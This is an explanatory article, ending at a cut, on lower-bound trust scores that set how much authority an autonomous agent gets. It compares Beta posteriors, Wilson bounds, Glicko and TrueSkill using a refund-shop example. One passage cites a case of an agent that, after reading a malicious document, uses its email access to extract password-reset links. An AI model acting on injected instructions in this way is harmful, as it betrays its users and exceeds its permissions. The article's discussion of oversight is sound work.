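# Lower-confidence-bound trust scores for autonomous agents

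## Trust scores and graded authority for autonomous agents

A trust score is a number that a system computes from an agent's record to decide how far to rely on that agent. An autonomous agent is a program, now usually built around a large language model, that chooses its own steps towards a goal and carries them out through tools such as a mailbox, a database or a payment service. Under graded authority, the agent may do more without a person's approval as its score rises, and less as it falls. A lower-confidence-bound trust score estimates the agent's average success from its record and subtracts a margin for uncertainty, which is larger when the record is short. An agent with a short record therefore gets less authority than an equally successful agent with a long one.

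Suppose a shop has two agents for refund requests and must decide which, if either, may pay out refunds without approval. One has handled 10 of 10 requests acceptably, the other 90 of 100. The first has the higher success rate, but ten tasks are weak evidence. An agent that succeeds only 80% of the time in the long run still handles ten in a row acceptably about one time in nine. The second agent's hundred tasks give a fairly reliable estimate of its long-run success rate. A lower-bound score, the mean minus k standard deviations, is higher for the second agent (0.83 against 0.76 when k is 2), and neither agent qualifies if the shop requires 0.95.

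### Reliability, reputation and authority

Reliability is the probability that an agent completes a task of a given kind acceptably. Nobody can observe this probability directly, but an operator can observe the agent's record of past tasks and their outcomes. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper on how people and agents should hand work to one another, describes a ledger for such records. For each task, the ledger holds success or failure, the time and computing power spent, whether the agent kept to its deadlines and constraints, and how good the delegator (the party that handed over the task) judged the result to be.

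An agent's record should not include the agent's own stated confidence. *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty* (2026) tested a controller that keeps the two separate. When only a language model's reported confidence rose, from 0.03 to 0.23, the authority the controller delegated to it stayed at 0.761. This result describes how the controller works and leaves open whether self-reports carry any information. The usual reason for distrusting them is that current models tend to be overconfident even when they are wrong, as Tomašev and colleagues note.

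The same paper separates reputation from trust. Reputation is the public, verifiable history of an agent's reliability. Trust is the private threshold that a particular delegator sets for a particular context, so an agent with a high reputation can still fall short when the stakes are high. A hospital and a shop may set very different thresholds for agents with the same record. The paper also defines trust as the delegator's degree of belief that the agent can do the task as intended, which is somewhat awkward because a belief is an estimate, not a threshold. Here, the trust score is that estimate expressed as a number, and the threshold is the score an agent must reach before it may take a given action.

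Tomašev and colleagues call the result of the comparison "graduated authority". Agents with little trust work under strict constraints, such as a cap on transaction value or mandatory oversight, while agents with a high reputation work with little intervention. They keep their access rights only while their trust metrics stay high enough.

An agent's principal, the person or organisation it acts for, declares in advance the maximum authority the agent can ever have. Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, uses "effective authority" for the part of this maximum that current evidence and policy justify, which is what the agent may do without approval at a given moment. Effective authority can shrink even if the agent has not changed. In Shajari's example, a trading agent passed its evaluation under certain assumptions about market volatility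 and liquidity. When a severe disruption breaks those assumptions, the system cuts the agent back from live trading to smaller positions, to trades that need human approval, or to recommendations only. New evidence can widen its authority again, up to the maximum. Shajari tested the scheme in one domain, with a simulated broker, so the test is better evidence that the concept can be put into code than that it prevents harm.

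### From a record to a distribution

Ten successes in ten tasks don't show that an agent never fails, even though its average success rate is 1. Bayesian statistics accounts for this uncertainty by using a probability distribution over all the values the agent's reliability might have.

The calculation begins with a prior, the distribution over an agent's reliability before it has any record. A uniform prior treats every value between 0 and 1 as equally likely. The probability of the observed record depends on the agent's reliability. An agent with a reliability of 0.9 has a probability of 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35, of succeeding ten times in a row, while an agent with a reliability of 0.7 has a probability of about 0.03. Multiplying the prior by these probabilities and rescaling so that the total is 1 gives the posterior, the distribution over reliability given the record. With a uniform prior,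 ten straight successes make a reliability of 0.9 about twelve times as plausible as 0.7.

When every outcome is a success or a failure and the prior is uniform, the posterior is a Beta distribution with parameters a and b, where a is the number of successes plus 1 and b is the number of failures plus 1. Each new success therefore adds 1 to a, and each new failure adds 1 to b. The extra 1s come from the prior, which has the same weight as one imaginary success and one imaginary failure. A stronger prior would start with larger numbers and take more outcomes to outweigh. The calculation assumes that all the tasks are of one kind and that the agent has the same chance of success on each, independently of the others.

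Two quantities summarise the distribution. Its mean is the average of the possible reliabilities, each weighted by its probability:

mean = a / (a + b)

The standard deviation measures how widely the possible reliabilities spread around that mean. It is the square root of the average squared distance from the mean, which for a Beta distribution comes to:

standard deviation = √( ab / ((a + b)² (a + b + 1)) )

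For the ten-task agent, a is 11 and b is 1, so the mean is 11/12, or 0.917, rather than 1. The table compares this agent with an agent with no record, the hundred-task agent, and one with a history ten times as long.

| Record | a, b | Mean | Standard deviation | Chance that reliability is below 0.8 | Chance that it is above 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1, 1 | 0.500 | 0.289 | 80% | 5% |
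| 10 of 10 | 11, 1 | 0.917 | 0.077 | 9% | 43% |
| 90 of 100 | 91, 11 | 0.892 | 0.031 | 0.5% | 1% |
| 900 of 1,000 | 901, 101 | 0.899 | 0.010 | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |

The last two columns show that the ten-task refund agent is far more likely than the hundred-task agent to be excellent, and also far more likely to be poor. A shop that loses little from a bad refund could reasonably choose the ten-task agent, but one that would lose a lot from a poor agent would prefer the hundred-task agent, which is almost certainly neither excellent nor poor. Because the ten-task agent has the higher mean, a preference for the hundred-task agent has to be based on the spread.

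A single failure also lowers the mean more when the record is short. If each agent fails its next task, the ten-task agent's mean drops from 0.917 to 0.846, while the hundred-task agent's drops by less than one percentage point.

### Two kinds of uncertainty

The standard deviation in the table measures uncertainty about an agent's reliability, not the randomness in the outcome of a single task. An operator who knew for certain that an agent's reliability was 0.9 still would not know whether its next refund would go well.

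Statisticians call the luck aleatoric uncertainty and the ignorance epistemic uncertainty. A fair coin is a common example of luck. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) notes that more data can't help a model predict heads with a probability better than 50%. *JUCAL* (2026) defines epistemic uncertainty as a lack of knowledge about the process that produces the data, which should shrink as observations come in.

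For an agent with a reliability of 0.9, a single outcome, scored 1 for success and 0 for failure, has a standard deviation of 0.3, whether the agent has completed ten tasks or a million. The standard deviation of the posterior for its reliability shrinks with evidence, from 0.031 after 100 tasks to 0.010 after 1,000. Cutting it to a tenth takes about a hundred times the evidence. A lower-bound score should use only the posterior figure, because subtracting the 0.3 would penalize an agent with a long record exactly as much as a newcomer with the same estimated reliability.

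The line between the two kinds of uncertainty is not firm, because it depends partly on what is recorded. Suppose the hundred-task agent's ten failures all involved orders in a foreign currency. If the record omits the currency, the failures look like bad luck at a rate of one in ten. Recording it would show that the agent is predictably less reliable on foreign-currency orders than on other tasks. *JUCAL* notes more generally that measuring additional features can reduce uncertainty that looked irreducible, and *Position* (2025), a paper on uncertainty in language-model agents, traces much of the disagreement over the boundary to differing definitions and choices of model.

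More evidence does not always help, either. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) proves this with a small example. A hidden bit is 0 or 1 with equal probability. Observations at one location are coin flips independent of the bit, while a single observation at a second location reveals it exactly. The uncertainty about the bit comes entirely from lack of knowledge, yet no number of observations from the first location reduces it. In the refund shop, the corresponding case would be an agent that has handled a thousand small domestic refunds and no large disputed ones. Its posterior for small refunds is very narrow, but how well that posterior predicts its reliability on disputed refunds depends on how similar the two tasks are, which cannot be determined by counting successes. This is why the definition of reliability refers to a task of a given kind.

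### Computed trust, from Marsh to tool-using agents

In his doctoral thesis at the University of Stirling, *Formalising Trust as a Computational Concept*, Marsh (1994) proposed a numerical model of trust that an artificial agent could use to decide whether to cooperate with another. He calls it "the birth of computational trust" in a later book chapter, *And so, to Calculations*.

Trust in Marsh's model runs from −1, complete distrust, to just under +1. He excluded +1 because it would mean blind trust, which he didn't consider trust because it involves no weighing of evidence. Each agent has a general disposition to trust, a level of trust in each agent it knows, and a level of trust in that agent for a particular situation. For example, Marsh would trust his brother to drive him to the airport, but not to fly the plane. Situational trust is the product of what the agent stands to gain, how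 important the situation is, and an estimate of the other agent based on past dealings. If the result exceeds a cooperation threshold, the agent cooperates. In the simpler version of the model, the threshold is perceived risk divided by perceived competence, multiplied by importance, so a riskier job requires more trust. Marsh acknowledged flaws in the arithmetic, such as a negative gain multiplied by negative trust producing positive trust.

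Marsh's model already has much of a modern trust score: a number that summarises experience, a threshold that varies with the stakes, and a starting value for strangers, for whom the general disposition to trust serves as a prior. It does not measure how much experience the number is based on. Marsh let the estimate be the mean of past experience for a realist, the maximum for an optimist and the minimum for a pessimist. The pessimist's rule and the lower bound are both cautious, but they behave differently as the record grows. One bad experience fixes the minimum for as long as the agent remembers it, and further experience can only push it lower. A lower-bound score tends to rise when the agent being scored keeps up the same success rate over more tasks.

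Marsh's trust value of zero is also ambiguous. It can mean that nobody has met the agent, or that the agent's mix of good and bad conduct has left the observer undecided. The two cases differ in the standard deviation of the posterior. An agent with no record and an agent with 50 successes in 100 tasks both have a mean of 0.5, but the standard deviation is 0.289 for the first and 0.049 for the second.

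The problem has become practical because agents now act on real systems and pass work to each other. They find and call tools through standards such as the Model Context Protocol (MCP), and A2A plays a similar role between agents. Most permission systems have not adapted to this. *SoK* (Shi, Du and colleagues, 2025), a survey of security in language-model agents, describes systems that check an agent's entitlements once, at login, and then leave its privileges fixed. An agent can use the same permission to read email to summarise meeting notes or, after taking in a malicious document, to extract password-reset links.

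An operator could instead try to check an agent in advance. Shi and colleagues argue that no procedure can decide, for every possible agent, whether it will ever break its permissions, because such a procedure would also solve the halting problem, which no algorithm can solve. It may still be possible to prove that a particular agent will stay within its permissions, but an operator without such a proof has to rely on observed behaviour.

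Delegation makes the shortage of evidence worse. Tomašev and colleagues write that an agent can do a task itself or give it to a sub-agent whose capabilities it knows fully, another agent it has come to trust, or one it has never worked with. Some models already treat these cases differently without a formula. In *Trust Between AI Agents* (2026), the more capable models checked a proven partner's work roughly 60–85% less, but checked more again after a single failure. The smaller models adjusted little or not at all.

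Systems that use a formula have to give a newcomer a starting score, and two recent designs start high. *AgentCap* (2026), a runtime control system for language-model agents, starts each agent at 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1. *Toward Standardized Cross-Vendor Agent Tool Trust Management in Autonomous Networks* (2026) starts at the maximum of 100 and deducts penalties. With a uniform prior and k = 2, the lower-bound formula gives a newcomer 0.500 − 2 × 0.289, or about −0.08, and negative results count as zero. The difference partly reflects how cautious the designers are, but a single score also hides whether an agent has a mixed record or no record. Under *AgentCap*'s default settings, an anomaly multiplies trust by 0.7, and each normal outcome then closes 1% of the remaining distance to 1. An agent close to full trust that has one anomaly, followed by about forty normal outcomes, is back at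 0.8, the same score as a new agent.

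## The score: mean minus k standard deviations

The lower-bound score turns the mean and standard deviation of an agent's posterior into one number:

score = mean − k × standard deviation

A negative result counts as zero. The operator chooses k. With k = 0, the score is just the mean. A larger k lowers every agent's score, and among agents with the same mean, it lowers the scores of those with short records the most.

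For a Beta posterior with parameters a and b, the formula for the variance, which is the square of the standard deviation, follows from the way the posterior updates. The probability that an agent succeeds at its next task is the mean, a/(a + b). If it does succeed, a grows by 1, so the probability that it also succeeds at the task after that is (a + 1)/(a + b + 1). Multiplying the two gives the probability of two successes in a row. This is also the average of the squared reliability, because an agent with reliability p succeeds twice running with probability p². The variance is the average square minus the square of the average:

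variance = a/(a + b) × [ (a + 1)/(a + b + 1) − a/(a + b) ] = ab / ((a + b)² (a + b + 1))

The bracketed term is how much one more success would raise the mean. At a given mean, the larger this increase, the more uncertain the estimate.

### Scoring the two refund agents

With k = 2, the penalty is 0.153 for the agent with 10 successes in 10 tasks and 0.061 for the agent with 90 in 100. Subtracting these from the means of 0.917 and 0.892 gives scores of 0.76 and 0.83, so the ten-task agent ranks second despite its higher mean. The two agents tie when k is about 0.53, and any larger k puts the hundred-task agent first.

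The prior alone lowers the ten-task agent's estimate from 1 to 0.917, which is still the higher of the two. *Bayesian-Agent* (2026), which describes a system for maintaining the skills of language-model agents, uses a posterior mean of this kind in place of the raw success rate. The system handles the remaining uncertainty through separate rules rather than by lowering the estimate. It explores a skill further when the skill has no observations or the posterior is still uncertain, and it retires a skill when failures dominate and the estimated success probability is below 0.45.

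Uncertainty can also raise an estimate. *BaRe-Mem* (2026), a paper on choosing which agents to consult, estimates a candidate's probability of being correct as Φ(μ/√(1 + v)), where μ is the candidate's expected score on a scale where positive means correct, v is the uncertainty about that score, and Φ converts the result to a probability. When μ is 1, raising v from 0 to 3 lowers the estimate from 0.84 to 0.69. When μ is −1, the same change raises it from 0.16 to 0.31. A candidate with no record gets 0.5, which is a sensible forecast when choosing whom to consult but is higher than the score a lower bound would give an unproven agent.

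### A standard deviation of zero

The usual estimate of the standard deviation for a success rate r over n tasks, √(r(1 − r)/n), is the wrong one for this formula. After one success in one try, r is 1 and the estimate is zero, so the formula subtracts nothing, however large k is, and the newcomer scores 1. The hundred-task agent scores 0.84 by the same method.

If the newcomer fails its second task, r drops to 0.5, the estimated standard deviation rises to 0.354, and the score falls from the highest possible value to zero, the lowest. With the posterior standard deviation, the score is 0.20 after the first task and 0.05 after the second.

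The error comes from treating the observed success rate as the agent's reliability. An agent with a reliability of exactly 1 would produce no variation, but one success is very weak evidence of such reliability. Ten successes in ten tasks produce the same false estimate of zero variation. Under a uniform prior, a and b are both at least 1, so the posterior variance is never zero.

### Ranking by votes and the Wilson bound

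Websites that rank items by user votes face a similar problem. Miller, in *How Not To Sort By Average Rating*, rejects two simple methods. One subtracts negative votes from positive votes, which puts an item with 5,500 positive and 4,500 negative votes above an item with a higher share of positive votes but fewer votes. Scoring an agent by its successes minus its failures would reward volume in the same way. The other uses the average, which puts an item with two positive votes out of two above one with 100 out of 101. *Ranking revisited*, from EFAVDB, points out that a single positive vote is enough for a perfect average.

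Miller recommends the lower end of the Wilson interval instead, a method that EFAVDB credits to E. B. Wilson in 1927. It works by testing possible reliabilities against the record. If an agent's reliability were p, its success rate over n tasks would have a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)/n). Wilson's interval contains every p for which the observed rate lies within z of these standard deviations, and the lower bound is the smallest such p. For the ten-task agent, with the z of 1.96 that gives a 95% interval, the bound is the solution of

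1 − p = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/10)

which is 10/(10 + 1.96²), or 0.72. For the hundred-task agent it is 0.83. The standard deviation comes from the p under test and not from the observed rate, so a perfect record does not make it vanish. Miller's two items get bounds of 0.34 and 0.95, which puts them in the order he wants.

Wilson's method needs no prior, but it cannot score an agent with no record, because n is then zero. Miller later returned to the problem in *Bayesian Average Ratings* (2012) with Bayesian methods, which he considered more flexible. Like the lower-bound score, his formula in *Ranking Items With Star Ratings* subtracts a multiple, z, of the posterior standard deviation from the posterior mean of an item's rating. It starts from one imaginary rating at each level. With only two levels, worth 0 and 1, it is exactly the lower-bound score with a uniform prior and k = z.

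The star-rating version would also suit an operator whose reviewers grade each task from 1 to 5. With Miller's example value of 1.65 for z, an agent with no grades scores 2.05. One top grade raises the score to 2.40, and ten top grades raise it to 3.82.

The table compares the methods for success-or-failure records.

| Record | Success rate | Success rate minus 2 standard deviations estimated from it | Lower-bound score, k = 2 | Wilson bound, z = 1.96 |
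|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | undefined | undefined | 0 | undefined |
| 1 of 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.21 |
| 10 of 10 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.72 |
| 90 of 100 | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| 900 of 1,000 | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.88 |

By a thousand tasks, the three methods that subtract a margin agree to two decimal places. Even at ten tasks, it matters little whether the lower-bound score or the Wilson bound is used, but the false zero has a very large effect.

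### How the score responds to successes and failures

A score that controls authority should rise when an agent succeeds and fall when it fails. Whether the lower-bound score always does so is not obvious, because a new outcome changes both the mean and the standard deviation. Taking the mean out as a common factor makes the answer easier to see:

score = a/(a + b) × ( 1 − k√( b / (a(a + b + 1)) ) )

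A success adds 1 to a. The mean rises, and the fraction under the square root shrinks because its denominator grows, so the second factor rises too. If the score was positive before the success, both factors were positive, so their product rises.

A failure adds 1 to b, which lowers the mean. The fraction under the square root grows, because b/(a + b + 1) increases with b, so the second factor falls too. A positive score therefore always falls after a failure, possibly to zero or below.

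For an agent with a good record, a failure changes the score much more than a success does. One more success raises the ten-task agent's score from 0.76 to 0.78, while a failure lowers it to 0.65. The failure lowers the mean and also widens the posterior, from a standard deviation of 0.077 to 0.096, because it conflicts with the record so far. For the hundred-task agent, a success adds about 0.002 and a failure subtracts about 0.010.

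The proof fails when the score is negative. If the second factor is negative, a smaller mean can bring the product closer to zero, which raises it. With k = 4, an agent with no record has a raw score of −0.655. A first failure lowers its mean from 0.500 to 0.333 and its standard deviation from 0.289 to 0.236. Four times the drop in standard deviation is larger than the drop in the mean, so the score rises to −0.609.

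A smaller k does not prevent the problem. With k = 2, the first failure lowers a newcomer's raw score from −0.077 to −0.138, as it should. Further failures raise it, and an agent that has failed all 100 of its tasks has a raw score of −0.010, above the newcomer's. A success can also wrongly lower the score. With k = 4, an agent with 99 failures and no successes has a raw score of −0.029, and its first success lowers that to −0.035.

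Setting negative scores to zero removes all of these cases. The second factor falls with every failure and rises with every success, so an agent at zero stays there after a failure, and a success never lowers the recorded score. But the newcomer and the agent with a hundred failures now both score zero. The operator has good reason to test only the newcomer, and needs the counts to tell the two apart.

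### Lower quantiles

A lower quantile, the value that reliability exceeds with a stated probability, rises after a success and falls after a failure without any such correction. A success multiplies the posterior density at each reliability p by p and rescales it, which shifts probability towards higher values and raises every quantile. A failure multiplies the density by 1 − p instead, which lowers every quantile.

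The 5% quantile of reliability, the value that reliability exceeds with 95% probability, is 0.05 for an agent with no record, 0.22 after one success and 0.03 after one failure. It is 0.76 for the ten-task refund agent and 0.84 for the hundred-task agent, so it ranks them in the same order as the lower-bound score. The quantile is slightly harder to compute, because a quantile of a Beta distribution generally needs a numerical routine, while the mean and standard deviation need only arithmetic.

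*LiSA* (2026), on adapting AI safety policies during use, describes a memory that gives each broad item a confidence score, which is a lower bound from a Beta posterior. The score never falls with more supporting evidence or rises with more contrary evidence. Two items with the same average get different scores if they have different amounts of evidence. The guarantee covers an item's reliability given the evidence collected so far, but not how that evidence came about, which the paper acknowledges depends partly on the system's earlier decisions about which items to use.

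Quantiles of this kind also appear in statistical methods that use no prior. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (2026), a paper on testing agents that modify themselves, uses the Clopper–Pearson lower limit, an exact confidence bound from 1934. For s successes in n tasks, this limit is a quantile of the Beta distribution with parameters s and n − s + 1. The posterior under a uniform prior has parameters s + 1 and n − s + 1. The limit is slightly more cautious because it keeps the imaginary failure that the prior adds but leaves out the imaginary success. At the 95% level, it gives the ten-task agent 0.74, compared with 0.76 from the posterior.

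### Chess ratings and Glicko

People had to compare long and short records in games and sports well before they had to do so for software agents. Arpad Elo's chess rating system, which the World Chess Federation (FIDE) adopted in 1970, gives each player one number and adjusts it after each game. As Glickman wrote in *The Glicko-2 System for Rating Players in Head-to-Head Competition* (2000), its "fundamental weakness" is that it treats all ratings as equally precise. Organisers partly make up for this by calling a rating provisional until the player has completed a fixed number of games, such as 20. The equivalent for an agent would be a minimum number of tasks, but that rule would treat an agent with 19 tasks very differently from one with 20, while treating all agents past the minimum alike.

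Glickman's own system, Glicko, dates from the mid-1990s and adds a second number to a player's rating, the rating deviation (RD), which measures the rating's uncertainty. His *Parameter Estimation in Large Dynamic Paired Comparison Experiments* (1999) gives a simple algorithm for populations of tens of thousands of players, for which a full statistical analysis would take too much computation to run regularly. In *Elo vs Glicko* (2012), Kaloumenos gives the 95% range as the rating plus or minus two RDs. The lower end of that range is a lower-bound score with k = 2. For a player rated 1,500, it is 1,400 if the RD is 50 and 1,200 if the RD is 150.

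In Glicko itself, the RD mainly controls how far a rating moves. Glickman's *Glicko-Boost* explains that players with large RDs usually have large rating changes, and that a game against such a player has little effect on the opponent's rating. Beating an opponent of unknown strength is only weak evidence of a player's own strength.

The RD also grows with time. At the end of each rating period, the original system replaces it with √(RD² + c²), where c is a constant, up to a maximum of 350. If a player stops competing, their rating gradually becomes as uncertain as a newcomer's. A Beta posterior built only from counts does not widen with time, so an agent that has been idle for a year keeps its old score, even if its developer has replaced the underlying model.

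### TrueSkill

Microsoft's TrueSkill rating system used a lower bound of this form to rank players on Xbox Live. In *TrueSkill*, Herbrich, Minka and Graepel describe each player's skill with a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The displayed rating is μ − 3σ, so a new player, with μ = 25 and σ = 25/3, starts at zero. They chose this rating so that only players who were highly skilled "with high certainty" would reach the top of the leaderboards. They call it the 1% lower quantile, although only about 0.1% of a bell curve lies more than three standard deviations below the mean.

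On the project's website, Microsoft Research explains to a player with a mean of 30 and a σ of 5 why a friend with a mean of 28 and a σ of 2 ranked higher. The player's displayed rating was 15 and the friend's was 22, because the player had not yet played enough games to establish the higher skill level with confidence.

Unlike the Beta score, a TrueSkill rating can rise after a failure. In an example on the site, eight new players compete, and the mean of the player who finishes seventh falls from 25 to 17.8. His σ also falls, from 8.3 to 5.1, because the match provides a lot of information about his skill. His displayed rating therefore rises from 0 to about 2.4, even though he lost to six of his seven opponents.

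A win can also lower the displayed rating. One player reported winning a four-person race against lower-ranked opponents and dropping about 50 places. Microsoft Research confirmed that this was not a bug. TrueSkill increases σ slightly before every game because the player's skill may have changed. A surprising result usually reduces σ by more than this increase, but a win over much weaker opponents provides almost no new information about the player's skill, so the player ends up with nearly the same mean and a larger σ.

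A success can also lower an agent's score if the operator uses a forgetting factor, a number below 1 that multiplies old evidence at each update. The proof that a success always raises a positive score assumes that counts only accumulate. If the operator multiplies a and b by 0.9 before adding each new outcome, the score of the agent with 900 successes in 1,000 tasks drops from 0.880 to 0.879 after a success, because the discount removes more evidence than the new outcome adds.

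The published tests of TrueSkill support tracking uncertainty more than displaying a lower bound, because they measure how well the system predicts results and do not test whether μ − 3σ is a better basis for a leaderboard than μ. On game data from the beta test of *Halo 2*, Herbrich and colleagues found that TrueSkill predicted the wrong order of finish for 30.8% of teams in free-for-all games, against 32.1% for Elo. In small-team games it did slightly worse than Elo, at 35.2% against 34.9%.

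Microsoft's matchmaking compares players by their means and accounts for their uncertainty, rather than using the lower bound displayed as their rating. A newcomer with a displayed rating of zero may therefore face established players with means near 25. Microsoft Research gives the quality of such a match as 57.6%, on a scale based on the chance of a draw, even though the displayed ratings are 23 levels apart. Against an established weak player only one displayed level away, the newcomer's match quality is 5.7%. The newcomer's displayed rating is low because the system knows little about the player, so it would poorly predict the next game.

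## Should uncertainty reduce an agent's authority?

Suppose the refund shop saves $2 of staff time whenever an agent pays out a refund acceptably without approval, and loses $18 whenever it pays one out wrongly. If G is the gain, L the loss and p the agent's reliability, the shop makes pG − (1 − p)L on average. The shop does not know p, but this expression is a straight line in p, so averaging it over the posterior simply replaces p with the posterior mean. A risk-neutral shop, which cares only about how much money it makes on average, should therefore permit the refund when

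mean > L / (L + G)

which is 18/20, or 0.90. A required mean of 0.95 would correspond to a loss 19 times the gain. In neither case does the standard deviation play any part.

This rule can contradict the lower-bound score. The agent with 10 successes in 10 tasks has a mean of 0.917, so it qualifies and earns the shop about 33 cents per refund on average. The agent with 90 in 100 has a mean of 0.892 and would lose the shop about 16 cents per refund. With k = 2, the hundred-task agent has the higher lower-bound score, and neither agent reaches a threshold of 0.90.

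Risk aversion does not change this for a single refund. There are only two outcomes, and the posterior mean gives the probability of each, so two agents with the same mean carry the same risk. A shop that particularly fears the $18 loss should require a higher mean, but the same one for every agent. A defence of the penalty therefore has to rely on something this example leaves out.

### Many actions, one unknown reliability

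An agent's permission usually covers many actions, which all depend on the agent's unknown reliability. If the agent is less reliable than its record suggests, it is less reliable in all of them, so its failures tend to occur together.

Consider two agents that each receive permission for 100 refunds. One has succeeded at all 8 of its tasks, which gives a Beta(9, 1) posterior. The other has succeeded at 899 of 998, which gives Beta(900, 100). Both have a mean of 0.9, so the shop expects 10 failures from either. If the shop knew an agent's reliability p, the number of failures would still vary by luck, with variance 100p(1 − p). Because p is unknown, the expected number of failures, 100(1 − p), varies too. Adding the two sources gives

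variance of failures = average of 100p(1 − p) + 100² × posterior variance

| | 8 of 8 | 899 of 998 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected failures in 100 refunds | 10 | 10 |
| Variance from luck | 8.2 | 9.0 |
| Variance from the unknown reliability | 81.8 | 0.9 |
| Standard deviation of failures | 9.5 | 3.1 |
| Chance of 20 or more failures | 15% | 0.3% |
| Chance of no failures | 8% | under 0.01% |

Whether the extra spread matters depends on how losses grow with the number of failures. If every failure costs $18, both agents cost $180 on average, and a risk-neutral shop still has no reason to prefer either. But if the loss grows with the square of the number of failures, perhaps because a run of bad refunds attracts fraudsters, the average loss is proportional to the square of the mean, 10², plus the variance. The eight-task agent's average loss is then 73% higher than the other's (190 against 110).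 If the shop's payment provider closes its account at 20 failures, the eight-task agent is about fifty times as likely to trigger the closure.

The spread can also favour the newcomer. If the first failure does nearly all the damage, for example by ending a contract, the shop should compare the agents' chances of having no failures at all. The eight-task agent might be close to perfect, while the other almost certainly fails about one task in ten. A trust score should penalise uncertainty when each further failure does more damage than the last, and reward it when each does less.

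The table assumes that the shop has to accept all 100 refunds. If it can instead review the first ten and withdraw permission, it avoids many of the worst cases and can learn about the newcomer while risking little money. This protection disappears when failures come to light late, such as when customers dispute charges weeks afterwards, or when a single action does irreversible harm.

Engineers who assess safety-critical software take into account how many times it will be used. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) describes a method by Littlewood and Wright that starts from a uniform prior and computes the probability that software will handle the next m requests without failure. After s requests without a failure, this probability is (s + 1)/(s + m + 1). A record of 4,602 flawless requests gives a 99% chance of handling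 the next 46 without failure, but only an 82% chance for the next 1,000. The record therefore supports a small grant of authority better than a large one, even though the lower-bound score is the same for both.

*The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) distinguishes the probability of failure-free operation from confidence that the failure rate is below some bound. For example, after 58 straight successes, an operator can be 95% confident that an agent's reliability exceeds 0.95, but the agent has only a 37% chance of completing its next 100 tasks without a failure.

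### Variance or standard deviation

Even where spread does harm, the usual theory of rational choice supports a different penalty from the one in the lower-bound score. Expected utility theory assigns a utility to each possible payoff and recommends the option with the highest average utility. Let a payoff have average μ and standard deviation σ, and let ε be its deviation from the average. For a smooth utility function u and small deviations,

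u(μ + ε) ≈ u(μ) + u′ε + ½u″ε²

where u′ and u″ are the first and second derivatives at μ. The average of ε is zero, so on average the gamble changes utility by ½u″σ², which is a loss when u″ is negative. Giving up a certain amount π would lower utility by about u′π. Setting the two losses equal gives the amount that the decision-maker would pay to avoid the risk:

π ≈ ½Aσ², where A = −u″/u′

A measures how quickly extra money loses its value to the decision-maker. *Dual Moments and Risk Attitudes* (2016) notes that this approximation has led to thousands of applications in fields from insurance to environmental economics. *Mean-Variance and Expected Utility* (Johnstone and Lindley, 2013) shows that the penalty is exactly this multiple of the variance when payoffs follow a bell curve and A is constant.

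Applying the approximation to n refunds gives a new condition for permitting them:

mean − c × [ mean × (1 − mean) + (n − 1) × posterior variance ] > L / (L + G)

where c = ½A(G + L). The term mean × (1 − mean) reflects ordinary luck and is the same for all agents with the same mean. The penalty for not knowing the agent's reliability is c(n − 1) times the posterior variance. It is zero for a single refund, which agrees with the argument at the start, and it grows with the number of refunds.

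The lower-bound score subtracts a multiple of the standard deviation instead of the variance, so its penalty shrinks much more slowly as an agent's record grows. Quadrupling a record roughly halves this penalty, while it cuts the variance penalty to about a quarter. The posterior standard deviation is 0.090 for the eight-task agent and 0.0095 for the 998-task agent, a ratio of about 9.5, while the ratio of their variances is 91. With k = 2, the lower-bound score subtracts 0.181 from the eight-task agent's mean and 0.019 from the 998-task agent's. If an operator sets c so that the variance rule also subtracts 0.181 from the eight-task agent's mean, it subtracts only 0.002 from the 998-task agent's.

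Economists call these two patterns first-order and second-order risk aversion, terms that Segal and Spivak introduced in 1990. Halving a small risk cuts the amount a person would pay to avoid it to a quarter under second-order aversion, but only to half under first-order aversion, as it does with the lower-bound score. *Asymptotic Analysis of Risk Premia Under Linear Risk Sharing* (2021) explains that expected utility leads to second-order aversion, while rank-dependent utility, which weights each outcome by its rank among the possible outcomes, leads to first-order aversion. According to *Probability Premium and Attitude Towards Probability* (2021), an investor with first-order aversion may refuse to put any money into a risky asset with a positive average return, whereas an investor with second-order aversion would invest at least a small amount.

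Expected utility can also produce first-order aversion if the utility function has a kink, as *A Theory of Reference-Dependent Utility* (2026) notes. A contract can create such a kink. If the shop owes a fixed penalty for every failure beyond the tenth, it should expect to pay about 3.7 penalties for the eight-task agent and 1.2 for the 998-task agent. These amounts are roughly proportional to the standard deviations of the agents' failure counts, 9.5 and 3.1. A shop with such a contract has a fair reason to subtract standard deviations, although the relevant standard deviation is that of the number of failures, which includes luck.

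Subtracting standard deviations can also favour an option that is plainly worse. Johnstone and Lindley use two lottery tickets to illustrate an argument by the insurance theorist Karl Borch. Ticket A pays 25 or −5 with equal probability, and ticket B pays 45 or −5 with equal probability, so nobody should prefer A. But A has a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 15, while B has a mean of 20 and a standard deviation of 25, so with k = 2, A scores −20 and B scores lower, at −30.

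The same error can affect an agent with a positive score. An operator might know from long records that one model has a reliability of 0.7 and another 0.9, but not know which of them an agent runs. If both are equally likely, the mean is 0.8 and the standard deviation is 0.1, so the score is 0.6. An agent known to run the weaker model scores 0.7. The lower quantile avoids the error because it is 0.7 for both agents.

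Borch concluded that nobody should take rankings by mean and variance seriously in practice. Johnstone and Lindley think his proof is too sweeping, since such rankings can be consistent if the possible gambles are restricted. Beta posteriors built from counts under a uniform prior are a fairly safe case, because a success always raises a positive lower-bound score and a failure always lowers it.

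### Worst cases and unreliable priors

The exact form of the lower-bound score comes from a different principle, planning for the worst plausible case. *Robust Optimization Approaches for Portfolio Selection* (2020) describes an investor who knows an asset's average return only within a margin of error. For an asset the investor holds, the worst average return in a 95% interval is the estimate minus 1.96 standard errors. In the refund shop, the same principle allows a refund if even the lowest plausible reliability is above L/(L + G). This is the lower-bound rule, and it applies regardless of the number of refunds.

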